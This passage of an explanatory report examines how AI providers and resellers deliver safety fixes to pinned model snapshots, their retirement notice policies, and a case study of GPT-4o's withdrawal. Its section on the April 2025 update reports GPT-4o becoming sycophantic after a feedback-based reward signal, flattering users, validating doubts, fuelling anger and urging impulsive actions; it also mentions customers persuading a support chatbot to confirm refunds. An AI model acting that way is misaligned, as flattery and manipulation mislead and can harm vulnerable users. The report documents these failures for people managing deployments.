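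Anthropic acknowledged in a report on the year to March 2025 that its partners "maintain their own screening and detection systems". The choice of reseller is therefore a safety decision for a business using a pinned snapshot, though few such businesses are likely to have chosen on that basis.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

A model with the same name can behave differently on different hosts for reasons other than filters. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of hosts serving Meta's open-weight Llama models with the output of Meta's released weights. The outputs differed by more than chance would explain at 11 of 31 endpoints. One common reason is quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs more cheaply.

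That comparison needs a trusted copy of the weights, which nobody outside the provider has for a closed model. Customers can instead compare an endpoint's current output with its past output. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with ordinary text, using a standard statistical test of whether samples collected at two times came from the same source. The test can also detect a mixture of two models behind one name. The paper suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

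A cheaper method uses log probabilities, the scores that a model assigns to each candidate for the next word. Even a small change to the weights, or to the software that runs them, tends to shift these numbers before it visibly changes the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints at 10 hosts for more than four months, requesting the scores for a single word-piece every hour. It estimates that this method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test that Gao and colleagues used.

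The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven hosts. When some of the hosts were asked about the earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which fits the providers' promise to keep the weights of closed snapshots fixed. This is weak evidence that they keep that promise, because the number depends partly on how many closed endpoints the researchers watched and on which hosts publish the scores.

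This form of monitoring may become harder. OpenAI does not provide log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so the hourly check doesn't work on it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for ordinary customers, who cannot see inside the model. It aims to detect whether the weights have changed since the first check, with few false alarms or missed changes and at little cost. The method applies to fine-tuning and to pruning, which removes part of the weights, and the paper also reports tests on live APIs.

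Such tests detect changes, but the customer still has to find out whether a change was a repair. A new filter or a cheaper, less accurate copy of the model could trigger an alarm. Even so, the shop would learn that its March test results may no longer hold, and could rerun its refund questions.

### Fixes to the provider's own apps

Providers write a system prompt for their consumer apps, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Providers can edit it quickly, and the changes reach every user of the app but not businesses on the API, which supply their own instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the prompts in Claude's apps do not apply to the API.

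A fix made in a chat website's system prompt does not reach businesses that use the model through an API. In the system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in parts of child safety. It said it had largely addressed these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, and was working on a training fix for future models. A business that built a support chatbot on the same model through the API got the weaker behaviour unless it wrote similar instructions itself.

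In a second example, the Opus 5 card reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that developers on the API add comparable safeguards. Developers can start from the one version of the core system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its current models. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search turned on.

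A safety score for claude.ai, or for ChatGPT, may therefore say little about the same model in the furniture shop's chat window.

### Moving an alias

A fix that a provider delivers by moving an alias misses everyone who pinned.

In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and published separate safety tests for the update, on subjects such as jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection and conversations about mental health. On 6 August it moved chat-latest to the newest model in ChatGPT. Its August changelog lists faster processing options and a lower price for gpt-5.6-sol, but no new version. A business that had named gpt-5.6-sol, as OpenAI recommended for production, apparently stayed on the July weights.

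The exception is when a host redirects a pinned name, as Google did with gemini-3.7-flash in October. This brings the fix to everyone but defeats the purpose of pinning.

### What the business can change itself

The shop's own changes work on any snapshot and with any host, and it can make them as fast as it can test them. The simplest is a prompt instruction telling the model never to confirm a refund and to pass such requests to a person. That should lower the failure rate, though a persistent customer may still get the model to confirm one.

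Filters that the shop chooses itself are more dependable, and several are cheap. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, which checks text for harmful content. Since June 2026, developers have also been able to get moderation scores in the same request that produces the reply. Amazon added a similar tool to Bedrock that month. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that lets a business run individual checks at any step of an agent's work. The checks return severity and confidence scores, and the business decides at what score to block, retry or log. Anthropic has offered API customers extra filters on request, and has suggested that Bedrock customers store prompts and replies in their own account for review.

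Like the host's filters, these general filters don't check for violations of the shop's own policy, but permissions can enforce it. The shop can let the model draft refunds but not issue them, and have ordinary code check the order against the returns policy before any refund is issued. A customer who persuades the model to break the policy then gets, at worst, a wrong message and no money, whichever snapshot the shop uses. OpenAI gives similar advice for agents that do security work. It recommends checking each proposed action against what the agent has approval to do, having a person approve risky actions, and refusing to proceed if no review is available.

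Of the five kinds of fix, a pinned business has the most control over this one, but someone there has to know about the flaw. The developers in Kim's study who learned from an error message that a model had been retired probably weren't following system cards.

| Fix | Who makes it | How fast | Does it reach a pinned snapshot? | What the customer notices | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
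| Retraining | Provider | Months between releases, then the customer's own migration | No | A new model name | The old snapshot keeps the flaw, and the new one may have others |
| Service-level safeguard | Whoever runs the servers, provider or reseller | 19 days or less for Fable 5 | Yes, if the host applies it to that snapshot | Errors, delays, false alarms, sometimes nothing | It may cover only newer models or only one host, and it doesn't know a business's own rules |
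| System prompt in the provider's apps | Provider | As soon as the provider edits it | No | Nothing | API customers have to write their own version |
| Moved alias | Provider or reseller | On a day the host picks | No, unless the host redirects the pinned name | Replies may change | It brings every other change in the new model |
| The customer's own prompts, filters and permissions | Business customer | As fast as it can test | Yes | The customer makes the change itself | Somebody has to know about the flaw, and prompts only reduce it |

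## How do AI companies and cloud resellers announce and retire old snapshots?

When a company retires a snapshot, it stops answering requests for it, so businesses still pinned to that snapshot must switch models or lose what they built on it. Retirement can therefore move businesses to a retrained model even if they never heard of the flaw. Developers and resellers set their own notice periods, mostly from two weeks to six months. Their published notices include dates and replacements but almost no information about flaws.

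### Notice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, and at least three months' for image models and specialised variants, such as those made for coding or for ChatGPT. Previews may get much less, "such as 2 weeks". These minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI sets no minimum for that case, so under its policy it could retire a dangerous snapshot on the day it announced the decision.

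OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice of the retirement of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini versions of both would retire three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice, and GPT-4.1 is not one of the chat, coding or deep-research versions it lists as examples of specialised variants. Businesses that had planned on the promised six months lost half their testing time.

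Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models and mentions no exception for safety. It gives each active model an earliest retirement date, normally a year after release. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, will stay available until at least 9 June 2027.

In 2025, Anthropic announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus about six months ahead. But in each of its six retirement notices since December 2025, it gave 60 to 62 days, about as long as Tursio's first migration took.

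Google promises to tell users of stable Gemini API models the exact retirement date in advance, but does not commit to a particular notice period. *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest possible retirement dates. Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 103 days' notice. On 15 June 2026, Google announced that three Veo video models, none labelled a preview, would retire on 30 June. At the start of that month, its schedule had shown only "Coming soon" for them. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews, but users of Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 11 days.

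Google also keeps some models running past the retirement dates it first listed. It had given 16 October 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, but in September it wrote that these models were not deprecated and would run until further notice, though only for existing users. On Google Cloud, it postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by more than five months, to 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's rules differ slightly from the Gemini API's. It announces a stable model's retirement date only after the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old model one month before it retires.

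### Notice from the resellers

Microsoft announces the retirement date of a generally available model when it launches the model, normally 18 months ahead. After 12 months, it closes the model to new customers. It emails customers with active deployments at least 60 days before retirement, or at least 30 days for preview models.

Microsoft is giving fewer models the full 18 months. In its June 2026 schedule, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 got the full period, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 got only 12 months. Microsoft also waits until 90 to 120 days before retirement to name the official replacement because, it says, models improve so quickly that an earlier choice might no longer be the best available. Government customers have the least time to switch, because Microsoft's government clouds usually offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives.

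Microsoft also "reserves the right to invoke an emergency retirement with shortened notice" if it finds compliance or security problems in a model, but it doesn't say how short the notice could be.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two sets of rules for retiring models on Bedrock. *Model lifecycle* covers models that arrived on or after 7 September 2026. Each model's card shows how much notice customers will get before retirement, which is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that arrived earlier. Those models stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months, and customers get at least six months' notice. The provider may raise the price from about halfway through that notice period. AWS uses "Legacy" to describe a deprecated model, which still works but has a retirement date.

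Neither set of rules has a general exception for safety. The only model with one is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's own terms on Bedrock, including their exception for safety or compliance. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in that model, it could retire it on both its own API and Bedrock under the same rule. AWS publishes no such arrangement for Claude.

AWS has not always kept to its six months between deprecating a model and retiring it. In October 2026 it deprecated five old Claude models in regions (groups of data centres) where they were still running, and retired them there 31 to 43 days later. Prices could rise from the day of deprecation instead of three months later. AWS gives no explanation, but Anthropic had retired all five on its own API by April, so AWS may have considered them overdue.

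Smaller sellers tend to give less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that serves mostly small firms and developers, emails customers 14 days before retirement. A week later it removes the model from its control panel, but software can still call the model until retirement. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* lets the company adjust these periods to match the schedule of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Snowflake sells a data platform that lets customers call models from database queries. Its *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) lists three models and the dates after which queries naming them will fail.

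A reseller may retire a snapshot before or after its developer does. OpenAI retires GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026. In its June schedule, Microsoft planned to keep GPT-5 until 6 February 2027, eight weeks longer, but to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI does. To find out when a snapshot will stop working, a business has to check the page of the company it buys from.

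| Seller | Minimum notice | Faster retirement for safety | On the retirement date | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | Yes, for safety or compliance | Requests fail | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None stated | Error 404 | None offered at present |
| Google, Gemini API | None stated for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Endpoint turned off, though Google has redirected some names | None offered |
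| Google Cloud | None stated | None stated | Error 404 | None offered |
| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 for previews | Yes, for security or compliance | Automatic upgrade or error 410, depending on the deployment | Fine-tuned versions only |
| AWS, models since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol | Requests fail | By private arrangement with the provider |
| AWS, earlier models | 6 months | None stated | Requests fail | By private arrangement with the provider |
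| DigitalOcean | 14 days, or the provider's schedule | None stated | Error 404 | None offered |
| Snowflake | None stated in its April 2026 notice | None stated | Queries fail | None offered |

### Who gets the warning

OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire. Anthropic does the same for customers with active deployments on its own API, but it tells those who use a cloud platform, "even one that Anthropic operates", to check the retirement dates themselves instead of relying on an email. So if the furniture shop buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry, it can't count on an email from Anthropic, even though Anthropic runs the service and sets the dates there.

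Microsoft's retirement dates for Claude models can differ from Anthropic's. In June 2026, Microsoft's schedule listed every Claude model on Foundry as a preview and gave 19 October as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic had announced on 5 June that the model would retire on 5 August, 75 days before Microsoft's date. Microsoft may have corrected its schedule since then, but a business that copied the October date into its calendar in June would not have known about any correction.

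Microsoft's emails go to the owner of the subscription, the billing account under which a customer rents services. In a small company, the owner may be whoever opened the account years ago, not the outside agency that wrote the software. Microsoft also posts advisories on a service-health page, and customers can set up a rule that sends them as text messages or automatic alerts.

Software can check for retirement dates too, which may help more than email. OpenAI's API returns a model's retirement date with its other data about the model, if OpenAI has set one. AWS's API returns a model's lifecycle status, and Microsoft's returns both. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage by model and by API key, the password a program uses to identify itself, so a business can find a forgotten program that still calls an old snapshot.

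Automated checks for model retirements have to account for different uses of the word "deprecated". In Microsoft's documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers. Microsoft's API labels such a model "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for one that has already retired, so a script that waited for "Deprecated" would raise the alarm after the product using the model had stopped working. DigitalOcean also uses "deprecated" for models that no longer respond.

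### What happens on the retirement date

Most hosts return an error for requests to a retired model. Anthropic, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean return the code 404, which web servers also send for a mistyped address. Microsoft returns 410, "Gone", which is clearer because it means the model existed and won't come back.

The message that comes with the error code may not mention retirement. In *No access to Gemini 3*, a thread on the forum of the agent-building platform MindStudio, alpersoy reported that an agent that had been running for weeks had failed with the message that the model "was not found or your project does not have access to it". MindStudio replied that Google had deprecated Gemini 3 and that customers' agents were now running on Gemini 3.1 automatically. The switch repaired the agent quickly, but moved it to a model its owner had presumably never tested.

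On Microsoft Foundry, the upgrade setting on a standard deployment determines when the customer receives a safety fix made in a newer model version. With OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable, the customer gets the fix as soon as Microsoft makes the newer version the default. With OnceCurrentVersionExpired, the customer waits until its current version retires, which may take more than a year. With NoAutoUpgrade, the customer gets the fix only if it upgrades the deployment itself, but it still can't use the old version past its retirement date.

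An automatic upgrade can reach customers before they can test the new model on the same type of deployment. Microsoft rolls out upgrades region by region and may move a deployment to a model that it doesn't yet sell separately in that region. Before it upgraded regional GPT-4o deployments to GPT-5.1, it had not offered GPT-5.1 as a regional deployment anywhere. The upgrade added the model to eight regions. Customers who wanted to test it beforehand had to use another type of deployment, such as the global one.

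Microsoft does not automatically upgrade provisioned deployments, which run on computing capacity that a customer has reserved. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the reserved capacity is fixed and a new model might need more of it to handle the same traffic. An automatic switch could then leave the customer's product slow or unable to answer everyone. Microsoft tells these customers to make sure they have enough quota (their allowance of capacity) for the new model before they migrate. Businesses that reserve capacity are probably among the heaviest users, so the deployments they must upgrade themselves may serve many people.

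AWS doesn't migrate customers automatically. Google's approach is hard to predict. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether requests naming a retired model would fail or go to a newer one, and was told that they fail with a 404 and that only the moving alias leads to newer models. But when Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October it did the same with two stable Flash models.

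If Google had a safety reason to remove a snapshot, a redirect would be the fastest way, because it also covers businesses that can't be reached by email. Those businesses would then learn of any new faults from their customers.

### Snapshots that stay in use after retirement

OpenAI defines a retired model as one that "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", but says that developers who ask its sales team may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its retirement date. On Bedrock, requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider for continued access.

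Neither company publishes how many customers have such an arrangement, which snapshots they run, when the access ends, or whether a serious flaw would end it. Dedicated capacity is probably too expensive for most small businesses, so the customers who keep a retired snapshot this way are likely to be large. Microsoft's fine-tuned models can also run for a year or more after the base model retires.

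Some businesses can lose access to a snapshot before its retirement date. On Bedrock, existing customers may lose a deprecated model after 15 days without using it. This could affect a business that has already migrated but is keeping the old snapshot as a fallback. To keep access, the business would have to send the old snapshot occasional requests.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to eventually make past models publicly available again. This means an old model could be studied, or restored for people who depended on it. A restored model would still have its original flaws, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to apply its newer filters to it.

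### What the notices leave out

OpenAI announces each retirement in a table row that lists the model's name, its shutdown date, the recommended replacement and the date of the notice. Anthropic's notices contain much the same information and often link to a migration guide. A notice about a safety fix would also have to cover what is wrong with the snapshot, how serious the problem is and whether it affects the customer's kind of use.

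Providers rarely give a reason for retiring a particular model. Anthropic's general reason is "to ensure capacity for new model releases", since the machines that serve an old model can't serve a new one at the same time. Google similarly restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to past users to keep enough capacity for existing work and new applications.

The companies mention safety only as a general benefit of newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic introduce their retirement schedules by saying that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones appear, and AWS lists safety among the improvements in new versions. A customer reading this would conclude that the old snapshot is less safe in some way, but would not learn how.

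The retirement schedules and histories of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS, DigitalOcean and Snowflake described above don't list a safety flaw as the reason for retiring any snapshot, or record any use of OpenAI's safety exception or Microsoft's emergency clause. These are only public schedules and release notes, so a company may have told customers about a flaw by email or published it somewhere that doesn't mention retirement. Providers' system cards do describe weaknesses of older models, but customers would have to connect these with the retirement notices themselves.

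The closest Google comes to stating a fault in an older model in its release notes is a comment about style. It described Gemini 3.6 Flash as "resolving developer feedback around output verbosity", and later made it the replacement for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers using 3.5 Flash could infer that its output was too wordy.

Customers may not be able to tell why OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's policy allows less than six months for safety or compliance reasons, so the company might have found something wrong with the model. It could equally have wanted the capacity back sooner, or decided that three months was enough for models this old. The reason matters because a business would want to leave a dangerous model at once, but could reasonably use the whole three months if OpenAI only needed the capacity.

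Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was closer to an emergency withdrawal than any of these retirements. The suspension was temporary and came under government pressure, but it shows that a provider can withdraw a model from all its customers at short notice when it has to.

Companies also have reasons not to retire models too readily. Anthropic lists three downsides of retiring models: users who value a particular model must switch to another, researchers lose access to models they are studying or comparing, and retirement "introduces safety- and model welfare-related risks". Model welfare concerns the possibility that a model's own interests matter morally. A rule requiring immediate retirement for every flaw would cause these problems more often and also break working products.

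### Counting the days of exposure

The length of time for which customers can go on using a flawed snapshot depends on three periods:

Exposure = days from the known flaw to the notice + notice period + extra days at the reseller

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a convenient example for showing the arithmetic because Anthropic and several resellers published their retirement dates for it. The retirement was ordinary, and Anthropic did not connect it with any flaw.

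Anthropic announced the retirement on 28 October 2025 and retired the model on its own API 114 days later, on 19 February 2026. AWS deprecated the model on Bedrock on the day of Anthropic's announcement. In its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, AWS told customers to migrate to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before 28 April 2026. AWS gave that as the retirement date for most of the regions where it sold the model, 68 days after Anthropic's own retirement date.

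Some Bedrock customers had much longer. An earlier version of AWS's *Model lifecycle* listed 30 July 2026 as the retirement date for AWS's two US government regions. In Mumbai and London, the model ran until 13 November.

| Where a business used Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Retirement date | Days after Anthropic's notice | Extra days after Anthropic's own retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 19 February 2026 | 114 | 0 |
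| DigitalOcean | 19 February 2026 | 114 | 0 |
| Amazon Bedrock, most regions | 28 April 2026 | 182 | 68 |
| Snowflake | 28 April 2026 | 182 | 68 |
| Amazon Bedrock, US government regions | 30 July 2026 | 275 | 161 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Mumbai and London | 13 November 2026 | 381 | 267 |

AWS let customers in Mumbai and London keep the model longest but gave them the shortest warning, deprecating it there only 34 days before retirement.

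The table leaves out the time between the discovery of a flaw and the notice, because no flaw was announced. Suppose that Claude Sonnet 4, the next model in the line, had corrected a flaw in Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4 reached Bedrock on 22 May 2025, 159 days before Anthropic's notice. A Bedrock customer in most regions could have kept using the flawed model for 159 + 114 + 68 = 341 days after the corrected one became available. In Mumbai and London the total would have been 540 days.

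In this example, announcing the retirement earlier would have helped more than shortening the notice period. If Anthropic had given its minimum of 60 days' notice, the Bedrock total would have fallen from 341 to 287 days, provided AWS had moved its own date up by the same amount. If Anthropic had instead announced the retirement when Sonnet 4 appeared and kept the same 114 days' notice, the total would have been 182 days. OpenAI's safety exception and Microsoft's emergency clause shorten only the notice period, so they have no effect until the company decides that a flaw is serious enough to retire the snapshot.

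Since Sonnet 3.7, the gap between Anthropic retiring a model and AWS retiring it has grown. Anthropic now gives about two months' notice, while AWS promises six for older models, so the gap is typically about four months even if both notice periods start on the same day. Sonnet 4 stayed on Bedrock for 121 days after Anthropic retired it. On AWS's current schedule, the gap will be 129 days for Sonnet 4.5 and 156 for Opus 4.1, partly because AWS deprecated Opus 4.1 a month after Anthropic did. A reseller can also retire a model first. Microsoft's June schedule set GPT-4.1's retirement from Foundry 92 days before its retirement from OpenAI's API.

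Each total is how long a business is exposed to the flaw if it uses the old snapshot until retirement. A business that migrates earlier is exposed for less time, and a filter on the host's servers may make the flaw less harmful until then. A private arrangement or a fine-tuned copy can extend the exposure beyond any date in the table. For all other businesses, the exposure ends when the snapshot is retired, even if they do nothing.

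## What happened when GPT-4o was withdrawn from ChatGPT but kept in the API?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but businesses can keep using two of its snapshots through the API until 14 January 2027, 335 days later. Microsoft's customers have different cutoff dates, the last in October 2027. In 2025, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because of how it treated users, and businesses pinned to a fixed snapshot never received that update.

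### The update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness there by May 2025. An update OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI said could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode adds that the model endorsed harmful ideas.

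In the later stages of training, OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

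The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users didn't have to do anything to get either change.

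OpenAI's API offered three dated snapshots of the general GPT-4o model, from 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. The newest was five months older than the faulty April update, and OpenAI does not change snapshots after release. Pinning to any of them therefore protected a business's customers from the fault.

It is unclear whether businesses that used chatgpt-4o-latest received the sycophantic April 2025 update. This was a moving alias, available since August 2024, that gave API customers the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, called it "risky to build software against" because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI updated the alias in March 2025 to match ChatGPT, but its two posts about sycophancy mention only ChatGPT. The sycophancy may have started before April, since Live Science's *'Annoying' version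 of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which could include the March one.

In March, OpenAI also said it planned to release that month's improvements in a dated model within weeks. If it had made a dated snapshot from the April version instead, users pinned to it would not have received the rollback. OpenAI's retirement lists contain no general GPT-4o snapshot dated after November 2024.

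### Criticism of GPT-4o in general

Some criticism concerns GPT-4o as a whole, not only the April update. OpenAI wrote, without naming versions, that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April. In August 2025, according to Willison (2025), the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had fallen short in dealing with delusion and emotional dependency. That November, an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned". VentureBeat reports the argument that the way OpenAI trained GPT-4o on human feedback made it especially prone to flattery, emotional mirroring and reinforcing delusions, and that users then defended the model because it pleased them.

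The 2024 snapshots may share some of this sycophancy because they come from the same line of models. But the critics were mostly reacting to conversations in ChatGPT, where OpenAI wrote the system prompt and kept updating the weights. In its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed the update's focus on short-term feedback. Neither that post nor the later one includes a sycophancy score for any of the dated snapshots, so a business using the August 2024 snapshot would have had to run its own tests.

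### Two withdrawals from ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Consumer accounts lost the older models without notice when they received GPT-5. Users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days Altman restored the model for paying users, promising "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

On 18 November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove the alias chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat gave the date as 16 February. It also reported at first that the change would affect businesses using GPT-4o for images and audio, but later corrected this. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the date applied only to the API and that the company had not announced any schedule for ChatGPT.

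On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, four days before the alias was due to go. Its main reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure, and it said there were "no changes at this time" for the API.

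ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o a little longer, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Custom GPTs then moved automatically to newer models. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, because they run on different models with a similar base.

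The users who objected were few, but *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some were using the API to set up their own copies at home. It estimated that about 100,000 people used GPT-4o daily, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users in total. Some disliked GPT-5.2 partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said in the article that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated people practise social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a close friend.

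These home-made copies show that withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT did little to end access to it. Anyone willing to open a developer account could still use the model through the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt.

### Microsoft's dates

The ChatGPT announcement also confused business customers. The day after the removal, a customer asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer site whether GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the family, would disappear from Microsoft Foundry too. "I need to switch it before my prod goes down," wrote Patel (2026) in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*. The accepted reply was that ChatGPT's dates did not apply, and that Microsoft would retire standard deployments of the May and August 2024 GPT-4o snapshots on 31 March 2026. Other deployment types, which run on reserved capacity or spread requests over several regions, would last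 until 1 October.

The reply also warned that a pinned product would fail on 31 March, but many customers' products did not. Microsoft's notice to customers, quoted in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, named GPT-5.1 as the replacement from 9 March and promised automatic upgrades to customers who had selected them. Whether a product broke or switched to a different model therefore depended on a setting that somebody may have chosen a year earlier.

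Microsoft did not apply the March deadline to the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, so some customers could switch to that snapshot instead of making a larger change. Kore.ai, which sells software for building AI assistants, told its customers in *Action Required* that they could do this without changing their prompts and keep GPT-4o until 1 October. Switching snapshots met the deadline, but it would have achieved very little if the purpose had been to get customers off GPT-4o for safety.

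Microsoft's June schedule still listed 1 October 2026 for all three snapshots. Core42, another cloud company, lists the November 2024 snapshot until 14 April 2027 in its *Model Deprecations and Retirements*, a later date than either Microsoft's or OpenAI's.

Fine-tuned versions stay available longest, and Microsoft has advertised this as a reason to become a customer. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that it would soon be the only company offering fine-tuning of these models (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Hundreds of customers had already put trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions. Microsoft first said customers could run these versions until 31 March 2027, then extended the date to 1 October 2027. Existing customers can also train new versions until at least 1 April 2027, a year after Microsoft retired the August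 2024 snapshot from standard deployments. A business could therefore launch a new product in early 2027 on weights from the summer of 2024.

### Three months' notice instead of six

OpenAI retired its own snapshots in two steps. On 22 April 2026 it announced that it would shut down the original May 2024 snapshot on 23 October, along with many other old models, to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. One developer replied in *Deprecation notice* that this was "simply not a good enough reason", and another said they would rather move to Mistral or to Chinese or open models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. OpenAI did give these customers the six months' notice it promises for generally available models.

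The August and November 2024 snapshots got only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Six months' notice would have run until 14 April. On 30 October a developer posted on OpenAI's developer forum, describing the shutdown in the title as "without required notice". Nobody had replied by the middle of November.

OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the shorter period and doesn't mention the company's exception for safety or compliance. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a trade blog's account written within a week of the notice, points out the missing three months and found no explanation either. In June, OpenAI had promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forced an early retirement. By November it had weakened its policy slightly by dropping that sentence, though it kept the exception.

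The January date had not changed when the same blog checked it on 26 November for Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Many of the businesses affected are probably small. A website owner may have installed a plugin in 2024 that uses GPT-4o to answer questions or draft text. The model's name may be in the site's database, where a search of the code will not find it. The last weeks before the deadline also fall over Christmas and New Year.

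OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It costs less per token than GPT-4o, but by default it reasons before answering. According to Digital Matters, this can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older plugin code that lets the model call other software. A fine-tuned GPT-4o on OpenAI's own API stops on the same day as its base model. Its owner cannot train a lasting successor there, because the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that customers could still fine-tune all retire that day too. OpenAI has also brought forward the cutoff for new training jobs from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026.

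### One model, several endings

The table lists the dates in order, with the model that the company moved customers to or recommended.

| Where people used GPT-4o | Version | Retirement date | Days after ChatGPT | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The version OpenAI kept updating | 13 February 2026 | 0 | Newer ChatGPT models |
| OpenAI's API, chatgpt-4o-latest | The ChatGPT version | 17 February 2026 | 4 | gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
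| Microsoft, Standard deployments | May and August 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 46 | GPT-5.1 |
| Custom GPTs in business workspaces | The ChatGPT version | 3 April 2026 | 49 | GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4 |
| Microsoft, other deployments | All three snapshots | 1 October 2026, as scheduled in June | 230 | GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI's API | May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 252 | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's API, including fine-tuned versions | August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 335 | GPT-6 Luna |
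| Core42 | November 2024 | 14 April 2027 | 425 | Not known |
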